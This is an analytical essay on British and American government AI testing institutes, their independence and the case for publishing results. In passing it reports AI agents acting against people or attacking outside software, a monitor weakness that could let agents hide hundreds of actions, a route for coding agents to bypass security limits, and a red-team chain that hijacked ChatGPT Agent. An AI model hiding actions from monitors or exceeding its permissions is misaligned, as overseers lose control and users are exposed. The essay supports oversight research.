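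Chris Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. While Fall was in charge, officials stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Some in the administration thought that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wanted more control over testing, and they complained that Trump's June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo from the same period discussed threats from AI without mentioning CAISI.

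By November, a White House office had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally, two former officials told the Associated Press. They didn't name the office publicly. Critics worried that the White House might alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the industry.

An informal arrangement is a problem even if nobody abuses it. When a law specifies who supervises an agency, Congress can ask that person why a report changed or never appeared. Under an informal arrangement, CAISI's official superiors could truthfully say they hadn't interfered, and the officials who did interfere would have no formal responsibility for the decision.

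The White House has decided whether the public can read CAISI's test results, though there is no documented case of it changing one. Cairncross was one of the officials who halted publication. His office later asked the companies to keep new models from AISI, so for a short time in the autumn it had helped both to stop CAISI from publishing results and to limit AISI's access to models.

Supporters of a closer link to the White House argue that it could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some force, because CAISI had little money and no power to act on its findings, and an independent office can't protect anyone if everyone ignores it. A warning that reaches the president's staff could lead to an intervention like the one against Anthropic, or at least to a serious conversation with the developer.

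But the same staff could suppress the warning. White House advisers disagree about how much testing they want. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that an overzealous process could slow new products, whoever ran it. A CAISI director who reports to people with that view might start reporting fewer problems to them. The promised benefits hadn't appeared by early November, when CAISI still had the same budget and no permanent director.

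### AISI and British ministers

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes AISI's researchers as working away from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. They still work for a government with its own interests. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants Britain to be an "honest broker" between countries on AI, and AISI's early access to models is one of his best arguments for giving Britain that role. Losing access to an important model would therefore embarrass ministers. When the White House request became public, British officials played down its likely effect.

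AISI's findings can also be politically useful. Burnham saw the results for GPT-6.2 Astra before AISI published them on 1 December, and before he said on 30 November that it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control. Warning a prime minister early is not improper, and there is no evidence that he influenced the results. A harder test of AISI's independence would be a finding that damaged the government's plans, such as a serious flaw in a model that ministers had just bought for the civil service.

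### What voluntary testing has reached

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it has covered products that no British or American law required developers to submit. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in detail how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and a computer for a customer, in July 2025. OpenAI had given the testers early access, so they already understood how the system worked when they attacked the released version.

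CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. The testers then combined them with a hijacking attack, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on any website where they were logged in.

A legal right to inspect the agent might not have produced a better result. The testers needed time with the product and help from OpenAI staff who were willing to explain it, and a company forced to cooperate might have offered only what the law required. Legislators would also have had to foresee this kind of product, which hardly existed when the institutes began work.

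OpenAI had good reason to help in that case, because attackers could have used the flaws against its customers and fixing them didn't threaten the product. Testing that depends on a company's consent is much less reliable when the testers are likely to conclude that a model shouldn't be sold, or when another government doesn't want them to see it. Mythos 5.1 reached its first customers without AISI testing it, and British law gave the institute no way to object.

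## Whether government testing mainly reassures

People who hear that a government institute tested a model may trust it more, even if they never learn what the testers found. A critic could argue that this is the main effect of confidential testing. Stated precisely, the charge is that announcing a test raises public confidence by more than the undisclosed results warrant. It doesn't require anyone to lie, but four things have to be true:

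- The public hears about the test.
- The public doesn't hear the result.
- People read testing as approval.
- The announcement would have come out whatever the testers found.

An announcement is evidence about a model only if safe models are more likely to get one than flawed models are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds of a flaw after the announcement = odds before × P(announcement | flaw) / P(announcement | no flaw)

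If sound and flawed models get the same announcement, the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. Any extra confidence then needs another basis, such as a belief that the testers' private advice improved the model.

### Announcements and disclaimers

Officials have publicised testing before there were any results. When CAISI announced new agreements for future tests in May 2026, Axios quoted its director, Chris Fall, as saying that the agreements would "help us scale our work in the public interest". In October, while AISI was still testing Gemini 4 Argon, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the tests were taking place.

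Developers sometimes publish unflattering test results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, included an unflattering result from AISI. The charge that government testing mainly reassures is weak when developers disclose results like this.

British officials have said they want testing to build confidence. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised "publicly accountable evaluations" and predicted that the institute would "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI. Staff at the AI Security Institute later wrote that independent testing "supports public confidence". This aim is fine if the models deserve the confidence, but a government that wants people to use AI has a reason to publicise its testing even when the results are confidential.

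The 2023 paper stated that the institute would not designate any system as "safe". The AI Safety Institute (2024) added that its evaluations weren't comprehensive, that it didn't guarantee the accuracy of its feedback, and that it wasn't responsible for developers' release decisions. It described its work as a "secondary check". Anyone who read these disclaimers would know that a test wasn't a certificate, but most customers will see only a headline or a line in a system card. No published rule requires a developer or a minister to repeat the disclaimers when mentioning a test.

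The charge is stronger against CAISI, which has stopped publishing its findings, than against AISI. But the White House had CAISI take down its May announcement, which is hard to explain if officials saw testing mainly as a way to calm the public.

### Whether people read testing as approval

No published survey seems to have asked people what they conclude when they hear that a government tested a model, so the available evidence is about related questions.

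Some evidence suggests that AI companies can gain public trust by associating their models with a government. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 American adults, conducted during the dispute over Anthropic's models. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% didn't know enough to have an opinion. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people compared regulatory schemes with different features. On average, they preferred government authority to private authority.

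Independent experts may be even more persuasive. Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025), which draws on more than 2,000 interviews, found that Americans trusted such experts to oversee AI far more than they trusted government or industry.

Research on whether labels and certificates increase trust is mixed. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), the two biggest reasons people gave for trusting AI were a responsible authority and their own experience of using it. But *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier experiments with conflicting results. Seals on shopping websites increased users' trust, while a 2024 study of AI certification labels found no effect. Another study found that labels could raise trust in systems below a certain threshold of trustworthiness. If that also holds for chatbots, an official endorsement could help the less trustworthy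 products most.

None of these studies tested the phrase "tested by government", which implies less than a certificate does. In a simple experiment, researchers could show people three versions of the same product announcement: one that doesn't mention a government test, one that does, and one that mentions it with AISI's disclaimer. If people rated the model as safer in the second version than in the third, they would be inferring something from the test that the institute doesn't claim.

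Other polls suggest that the public isn't easily satisfied. In Verasight's survey, 89% said companies should have to disclose their safety-test results. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by an American advocacy group, found that 59% supported government testing and 23% opposed it. Asked to choose, 65% preferred a required review before release and 22% a voluntary one. These answers show that people want more than the present arrangement, but they don't show whether people know what that arrangement is. A voter could want a required review, wrongly believe that one already exists, and be too confident in the latest model as a result.

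Testing hasn't made Americans comfortable with AI in general. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. Opinion might have worsened more without government testing, but testing could also have contributed to the decline, since some of AISI's findings that year were alarming. Testing could also reassure a smaller audience, such as a company deciding which model to buy, and a national poll wouldn't show that.

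### A worked example

Suppose developers are about to release 1,000 models, 100 of which have a serious flaw. Government testers catch 60% of the flawed models and never raise a false alarm. They therefore flag 60 models and give the other 940 a clean result, though 40 of those 940 are flawed.

If the institute publishes its results, a customer who sees a clean result can put the chance of a serious flaw at 40 in 940, or about 4.3%. If the results stay private but developers repair 80% of the flaws the testers caught, 48 models are fixed and 52 of the 1,000 remain flawed, or 5.2%. If developers repair nothing, all 100 flawed models go on sale.

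| After the test | What the public knows | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The institute publishes a clean result | The testers found no serious flaw | 4.3% |
| Results stay private, and developers repair 80% of caught flaws | A test took place | 5.2% |
| Results stay private, and developers repair nothing | A test took place | 10% |

More generally, suppose *p* is the share of models with a flaw, *c* the share of flaws that testers catch and *r* the share of caught flaws that developers repair. The chance that a model has a flaw is then *p*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *pc*) after a published clean result and *p*(1 − *cr*) after private testing.

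The example supports much of the case for confidential testing. Private testing with repairs reduces the number of flawed models by almost half, and customers benefit even if they never hear about it. Publishing the results would show customers which models to worry about, since 12 of the 60 flagged models (20%) would still have a flaw after the repairs. Publication wouldn't by itself fix those 12, but it might shame developers into fixing them.

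But the critics are right that the public can't tell a risk of 5.2% from one of 10%, because the announcement is the same in both cases. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely should estimate the risk at 7.6%. If they instead treat the announcement as a clean result, they will estimate it at 4.3%, and the difference of 3.3 percentage points is unwarranted reassurance.

That reassurance does harm if people become less careful. For example, a hospital's own precautions might protect it from half of a model's flaws. Without government testing, it would face a 5% chance of a flaw that could hurt it. Confidential government testing, followed by repairs, would lower that chance to 2.6%. But if the hospital heard that the government had tested the model and dropped its precautions, its risk would rise to 5.2%, slightly higher than without government testing. If it dropped its precautions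 and the developers had repaired nothing, its risk would be 10%.

This calculation uses invented numbers, and the catch rate affects the result most. If testers caught only 20% of the flaws, the risk would be 8.2% after a published clean result and 8.4% after private testing with repairs. With tests that weak, even publishing the results in full would give people little reason for confidence.

### Auditing as ritual

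Critics of audits have long worried that audits can reassure people without protecting them much. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He studied the rapid spread of audits through British public life and argued that people demanded more of them without good evidence that they worked. He also argued that auditors often examined an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and that organisations then rearranged themselves to give auditors something to check.

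*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) applies this literature to AI. It quotes Power's description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable" and cites another researcher, Pentland, who wrote that auditing turns something untrustworthy into a form that "auditors and the public can be comfortable with". In these accounts, even if the auditors are honest and skilled, the comfort comes from the fact that an audit took place, so it can persist whether or not the audit found anything useful.

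Some of the publicity around government testing fits this description. CAISI's count of its evaluations, for example, shows how much testing it did but not what the testing achieved. Much of AISI's work doesn't fit it well, because its staff attack the model itself rather than only reviewing the developer's procedures. An institute that mainly wanted to reassure would have little reason to reveal that a model had beaten its hardest cyber test, or that models in its own evaluation had acted against real people.

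A more modest idea from accounting fits both institutes. The "expectation gap" is the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor has agreed to do. For instance, shareholders may expect auditors to find every fraud, when the auditors only promised reasonable assurance that the accounts have no serious errors. AISI promises very little in its disclaimers, so the gap between what the public expects of its testing and what it has agreed to do could be large.

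In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answered critics of his thesis with a model in which the audit trail helps to shape the organisation. Something similar could happen in AI if developers concentrated on the dangers that government testers measure and neglected the rest. Test results would then look better each year, while the public learned less from them about the models' overall safety.

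"Safety-washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", means making an AI product or company look safer than it is. Brundage and colleagues report that public scepticism about corporate safety-washing is rising. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), buyers can't reliably distinguish trustworthy systems from those that "merely perform responsibility". A government test with a private result doesn't help them, because careful and careless developers can both truthfully say their models were tested.

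The paper's remedy is independent certification, like that used in finance and food safety, which turns a complicated assessment into a signal that buyers can understand. This would answer the charge that testing mainly reassures only if the assessment behind the certificate were reliable, and AISI's staff thought the science was too young for that. *Auditing of AI* (2024) warns that even established safety audits can become box-ticking and create a false sense of security that makes accidents more likely.

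### Critics and defenders

Two critics quoted in the Associated Press report of November 2026 questioned the government's role in the American system. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, noted that officials were also encouraging companies to evaluate themselves or hire outsiders, and asked "what role does government testing actually play in that scenario?" Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argued that leaving the government's role unclear weakened independent checks on AI. He said decisions of such consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye", and that this wasn't happening.

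Their complaints help explain how announcements of testing could mislead people, though neither of them claimed in the report that this had happened. If even specialists can't say what a government test is for, ordinary customers have to guess, and may well assume it works like the approval of a new drug.

Defenders such as Narayan can point out that private repairs are valuable without any publicity. The worked example supports them, provided that developers actually make the repairs. However, this argument supports the testing but not the announcement, because customers would be just as safe if a developer fixed the flaws and said nothing about the government's involvement.

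A second reply is that testing builds expertise that governments will need to write laws. Donelan's department argued in 2023 that governments could develop effective rules only if they understood the technology better. AISI's staff have since worked on thresholds, meaning specific abilities that should trigger action by a developer. A legislator who wanted to ban the release of certain dangerous models would need something like these thresholds, which would be hard to produce without years of practice on real models. Governments can gain this expertise without telling the public about individual results.

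The value of that expertise still depends partly on whether the laws are passed. *Safety first?*, a 2024 article from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argued that AISI's approach was failing to give appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for legal powers to replace voluntary testing and for closer work with the regulators of particular industries. The public seems to agree that laws are needed. In the institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey.

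Voluntary testing could make such a law seem less urgent, because ministers can point to the institute when asked what they are doing about AI. There is no direct evidence that British ministers have delayed legislation for this reason. But by December 2025, two years after Donelan's department promised that testing would inform the rules, the institute was well established and the rules hadn't followed. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that meaningful AI legislation appeared to have stalled, although 89% of people in its latest poll wanted an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

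## Ways to keep sensitive findings confidential and still answer to the public

AISI and CAISI could tell the public more about their tests without a new law, even if British AI legislation has stalled. Other reforms, such as a right to inspect a model against its developer's wishes, would require legislation. The substitution claim has five premises, which concern the testers' access, independence, findings and influence, and the public's grounds for belief. Each reform supports some of these premises but does little for the others.

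### A short public record of every test

The cheapest reform is a one-page record of each government test, published on the day the developer releases the model. The institute would write it, so customers wouldn't have to rely on the developer's account. For an invented model called Heron, it might contain only this:

- Version: a checkpoint from 2 March, with safeguards off. The developer kept training the model until 27 March.
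- Dates: 3 to 14 March.
- Tests: automated tests of hacking and biology, with no expert red-teaming.
- Verdict: Heron crossed the institute's threshold for dangerous hacking help. The developer has since changed its filters, but the institute hasn't checked them.
- Edits: the developer asked for two changes to this text. The institute accepted one, a factual correction.

An attacker would learn very little from this, but a bank's security staff would learn that nobody in government had tested the final version and that only the developer had vouched for the filters.

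Even a plain verdict can be hard to use if readers don't know which version of the model was tested. Meta reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from its Llama 3.1 model. Bowen and colleagues pointed out that readers couldn't tell whether this described the model with or without its safeguards.

Some testers outside government already promise to disclose more. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit Transluce commits to reporting what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI has shared some of the confidentiality and publication terms it agrees with outside testers, so such terms evidently don't have to stay secret.

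According to the AI Security Institute, members of an international network of government institutes thought templates for evaluators' reports could be useful but disagreed about how flexible they should be, because evaluations vary so much. This variation makes full results hard to standardize, but it matters much less for a one-page record, since every test has a version and a start date.

A fixed record would mainly give the public reason to believe the testers, but it could also protect the testers' independence. When staff decide case by case what to publish, a developer can object to a decision and hint that it may withhold its next model. Developers have less to bargain over if staff use the same form for all of them.

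The record wouldn't improve the tests or require anyone to act on the results. Staff could still soften a verdict, and a government could stop the records, as the White House did with CAISI's reports. The institute would also have to list the major models it hadn't tested. Otherwise, when a model had no record, readers couldn't tell whether the institute hadn't tested it or hadn't published the record. Other countries also have reasons to want this information. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, notes that governments don't want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments.

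### Publishing after the repair

The established practice in software security is for a researcher to report a dangerous flaw privately and for the company to repair it before the details are published. Under OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, researchers keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days of each report.

The same approach has worked for a government test. CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, and on 12 September OpenAI described the flaws, how the testers had combined them, and how often the attack succeeded. Readers learned a lot about the quality of CAISI's work, and the weakness revealed to attackers was one OpenAI had already repaired.

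An institute could publish even less and still be useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, testers caught 60 of 100 serious flaws and developers repaired 48 of those. If the institute reliably retested the repaired models and published only whether it still knew of a serious flaw in each model, customers would see a warning on 12 models. The risk for each of the other 988 would be about 4%, because 40 of them would have flaws that the testers had missed. If the results stayed private, customers would face a risk of 5.2% and would not know which models to avoid.

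A public deadline would also give developers a reason to finish their repairs, making it more likely that findings change releases. But the developer must not control the deadline. OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays people who report security flaws, began in 2023 with a ban on disclosing them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, objected in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* that flaws the company chose not to fix could still be dangerous and that "the public should be informed".

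The same programme excluded jailbreaks because, according to its rules, model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". GPT-6 Astra's tendency to attack outside software projects is an example. If an institute had to wait for a complete fix before publishing such a finding, it might never publish it.

Ninety days is also a long time in this industry. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A verdict on the older model published 90 days after its release would have come out after many customers had already moved to the new one. It would be better to publish the verdict at release and delay only the attack details.

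### How drug and car regulators do it

Drug regulators combine confidential evidence with public conclusions. A company gives the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial data and manufacturing details, much of which stays secret. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish its reviews within 30 days, with trade secrets removed. By law, the reviews must include a summary of important disagreements, among the reviewers or with the company, and of how the agency resolved them. The European Medicines Agency also publishes its assessments of drugs it refuses to recommend.

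AISI could adopt the practice of reporting disagreements. If a developer claims that its account monitoring would stop an attack and the testers doubt it, a public summary could include both views without describing the attack.

The comparison with drug regulation is weaker in other respects. A company can't sell a drug without satisfying the FDA, so it hands over its data even if it expects a critical review, whereas AISI and CAISI can't stop a sale. A drug's active ingredient stays the same for years, but a developer can change a model every few weeks and leave the published review out of date. Drug trials measure outcomes agreed in advance, such as survival, while AI testers are still working out which results should worry them. Patients can also refuse a drug after reading about its side effects, but people can't opt out of a cyberattack that someone else carries out with an AI model.

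American car regulation depends less on the manufacturer's cooperation. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the road-safety agency can order a recall of any that don't. For its public crash ratings, the agency gets cars from ordinary dealers, so it tests what customers drive, and a manufacturer can't supply a specially strengthened car or refuse to take part.

AISI could borrow this idea by opening an ordinary paid account after a release and repeating a few of its tests to check whether the product behaves like the version the developer supplied. This couldn't replace early testing, because a paid account has the safeguards on and is available only after the public has the model. Safeguards, unlike cars in a crash test, also face attackers who keep trying new prompts until one works, so a good safeguard rating can become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

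### Testing without exchanging secrets

An institute doesn't want a developer to see its questions about biological weapons, and the developer doesn't want the institute to hold a copy of its model. They could still run the test in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company running the machine can't read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside, which both sides can check before they send anything to make sure that the enclave will run only the program they agreed on.

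Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a trial of this method in 2024 by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. It had four steps:

1. AISI put its questions on its own server and Anthropic put a model on another. Each added a made-up version in the same format.
2. A researcher used the made-up versions to write the test program, and submitted it with rules for what could go in, what could come out and how it could run.
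3. Both organisations read the program, checked the enclave and approved the run.
4. The enclave received the model and the questions over encrypted connections, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

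Anthropic and AISI used no real secrets in the trial. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own, and AISI used five rows of a public biology dataset. The researcher could see the model's design. Beers and Toner (2025) explain in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic could read AISI's test program but not its questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial didn't reach its main goal of protecting both sides' actual confidential material.

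A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google DeepMind had let two outside groups test a small Gemini model in an enclave. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, drew prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from a reserve that no model had ever processed.

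Google didn't want to reveal all the code that runs its model, but hidden code could copy the prompts and send them out. OpenMined's software can let a company black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) admit in *Double Blind Evals* that they couldn't apply this check to everything, because rewriting Google's own components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew that the check was incomplete and accepted this.

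AVERI also had to trust Google with the enclave's security. An enclave keeps its contents private as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together to break it. In this trial, Google owned the model, provided the cloud and ran the service that verified the enclave. A government institute could reduce the problem by using another company's cloud, though the developer would then have to trust that company with its model.

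The method also has to work for larger models and for red-teaming. The Gemini model ran on a single chip, while the largest models need many, and the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about the model's design. Both trials used fixed sets of prompts, but red-teamers change their attack after each reply, so their prompts would be harder to approve in advance.

If an enclave works at scale, it would support the testers' independence, because a developer couldn't train its next model on questions it had never seen. It could also support the premise about access. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes hardware that could prove a test ran on the relevant model without revealing the model's details. Beers and Toner list protection against swapping an audited model for another as a future feature, so the 2024 trial didn't provide it.

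Testing a model in an enclave still requires the developer's consent, because the model's owner can reject any program it dislikes. Beers and Toner argue that security and trade secrets are no longer sufficient reasons for companies to refuse researchers, and that legislation should support important projects when a company still refuses.

### Legal powers in Europe

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's information isn't enough to show compliance with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to evaluate it.

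The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

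These powers support the two premises that voluntary testing can't guarantee, which are that testers get access and that their findings change a release. A developer that sells a model in Europe can't lawfully refuse an evaluation just because another government would prefer it to.

But the office can evaluate a model under Article 92 only if the developer's information has a gap or the office suspects a risk, so these evaluations aren't routine checks before release. A confidential warning can't prompt one if it never reaches Brussels. The office also needs skilled testers to use its right of access well. Article 92 doesn't require the office to publish its findings, and the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. Europeans could therefore have a stronger tester than Britain has and still know little about its conclusions, unless the Commission published something like the one-page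 record.

### Audits and lawsuits in American states

Illinois will require independent audits from 2028 under SB 315, and California adopted laws on AI auditors in 2026. A developer cannot refuse a compulsory audit, but how independent the auditor is depends on other details. If a developer can choose and pay its auditor, and replace it after a critical report, the auditor has much the same reason to be cautious as an institute that depends on the developer's goodwill.

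An audit also needs a clear standard. If a company's safety policy is vague, an auditor could truthfully confirm that the company followed it, even though it required very little. State audits would be more useful if the law set measurable requirements and made the auditor's conclusion public. They would complement government testing because they can check a company's conduct over a long period, including whether it acted on earlier warnings, which a test in the weeks before a launch can't do.

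Developers may not oppose every such law. Thezvi reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a second essay on pacing AI development, listing five elements he thinks legislation should include.

States can also sue AI companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal records, some of which may become public. But this is a slow way to learn about a model, and lawsuits usually start after something has gone wrong.

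### Evaluators inside the company

OpenAI tried embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, before it made its public pledge in September 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff.

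The results support the case for deep access. The researchers found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security limits and act with their users' full permissions. An outsider who could only send prompts to a finished model would have had little chance of finding either.

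OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the two groups couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a larger programme:

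- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. It is sending six people for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
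- Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo plans two public reports. The publication terms, described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are better than those in the summer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that.

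Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to similar redactions, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because the public has no other way to learn about those models. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance. No legislature or regulator is listed as a recipient.

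OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team in advance and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce's announcement includes no rule about who could remove an evaluator or end the pilot early. The two organisations intend to do a longer assessment in 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will still need OpenAI's agreement to that assessment when it writes its first report. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, and a rule that OpenAI couldn't dismiss an evaluator without the committee's consent would remove another.

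Critics think the programme doesn't provide the employee-like access it promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. Employees, she said, "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such work, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees it hadn't already approved (both reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

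UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. These exceptions are reasonable, but OpenAI decides when they apply. Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

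Embedded evaluators most strongly support the premises about access and finding hazards, because they can examine training and internal use, which a government test shortly before release may miss completely. Their effect on public confidence will depend on the reports, none of which had appeared by early December.

### Legislators and cleared experts

Some findings are too sensitive to publish even in a careful summary. Legislators could read them on the public's behalf, as they already do with intelligence. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, examines the intelligence agencies' secret work. It removes sensitive passages from its published reports and must disclose that it has done so. METR and Redwood couldn't make the same disclosure about their summary of the summer pilot.

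A similar committee could read AISI's unpublished results once a year and report whether the public records matched them. It could also ask whether a minister had delayed or softened a finding, or whether a developer had ignored one. Its report would give the public more reason to believe the records without revealing any attack. In the United States, such a committee would let members of Congress find out what CAISI had told American developers.

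Few legislators could judge whether a biology test was any good, so they would need expert advisers with security clearance. There is some evidence that a second group of experts would find things the first had missed. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed a published argument by Google DeepMind that its models could not scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims of their own. The reviewers found substantial new concerns that affected how far the argument applied. DeepMind's staff know their models better than any reviewer does, but they also had an interest in the conclusion.

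That review was possible, and open to any expert, because DeepMind had published its argument. A government chooses its own cleared advisers, and may choose people it finds agreeable. The advisers also can't explain their reasons in public, so everyone else has to trust another confidential judgement. Letting the legislature appoint the advisers, and letting them publish a dissent, would do more to make them independent than to help the public judge their reasoning.

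### Cost, leaks and withdrawal

Developers and governments could object to the cost of these measures. The one-page record should add little, because the institute already writes up its results for the developer. Enclaves slow the computer by less than 5%, and the 2024 trial showed that their main burden is the staff time needed for legal agreements and code review. Embedded evaluation takes a lot of skilled staff time. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months on one company, and few organisations could do that for every developer, so it makes sense to save it for the companies with the most capable models.

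Leaks are a more serious concern. Reuters reported, in the article that The Straits Times carried, that developers worry evaluators will take what they learn to a rival. In the summer pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose company-issued devices never left the building. Such precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it, because people remember what they read. Each adviser or legislator cleared to see the confidential material adds to the risk. The public record adds none because it doesn't show that material to anyone new, and an enclave lets fewer people see it than an ordinary test does.

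Developers might also respond to new demands by withdrawing from testing, as they already can. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 caused concern within the British government. Legal powers to require testing are the most direct answer, though a developer could still keep a model out of a country whose rules it disliked. Avoiding inspection this way would be expensive in the European Union, which has about 450 million people.

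Without such powers, an institute has to ask for terms that developers will accept. Less than a month after METR and Redwood publicly described weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publish unfavourable conclusions, so criticism doesn't always end cooperation. Developers would concede less by agreeing to the one-page record than OpenAI did. If a developer still refused, the institute could publish a record with the model's name, its release date and the words "not tested".
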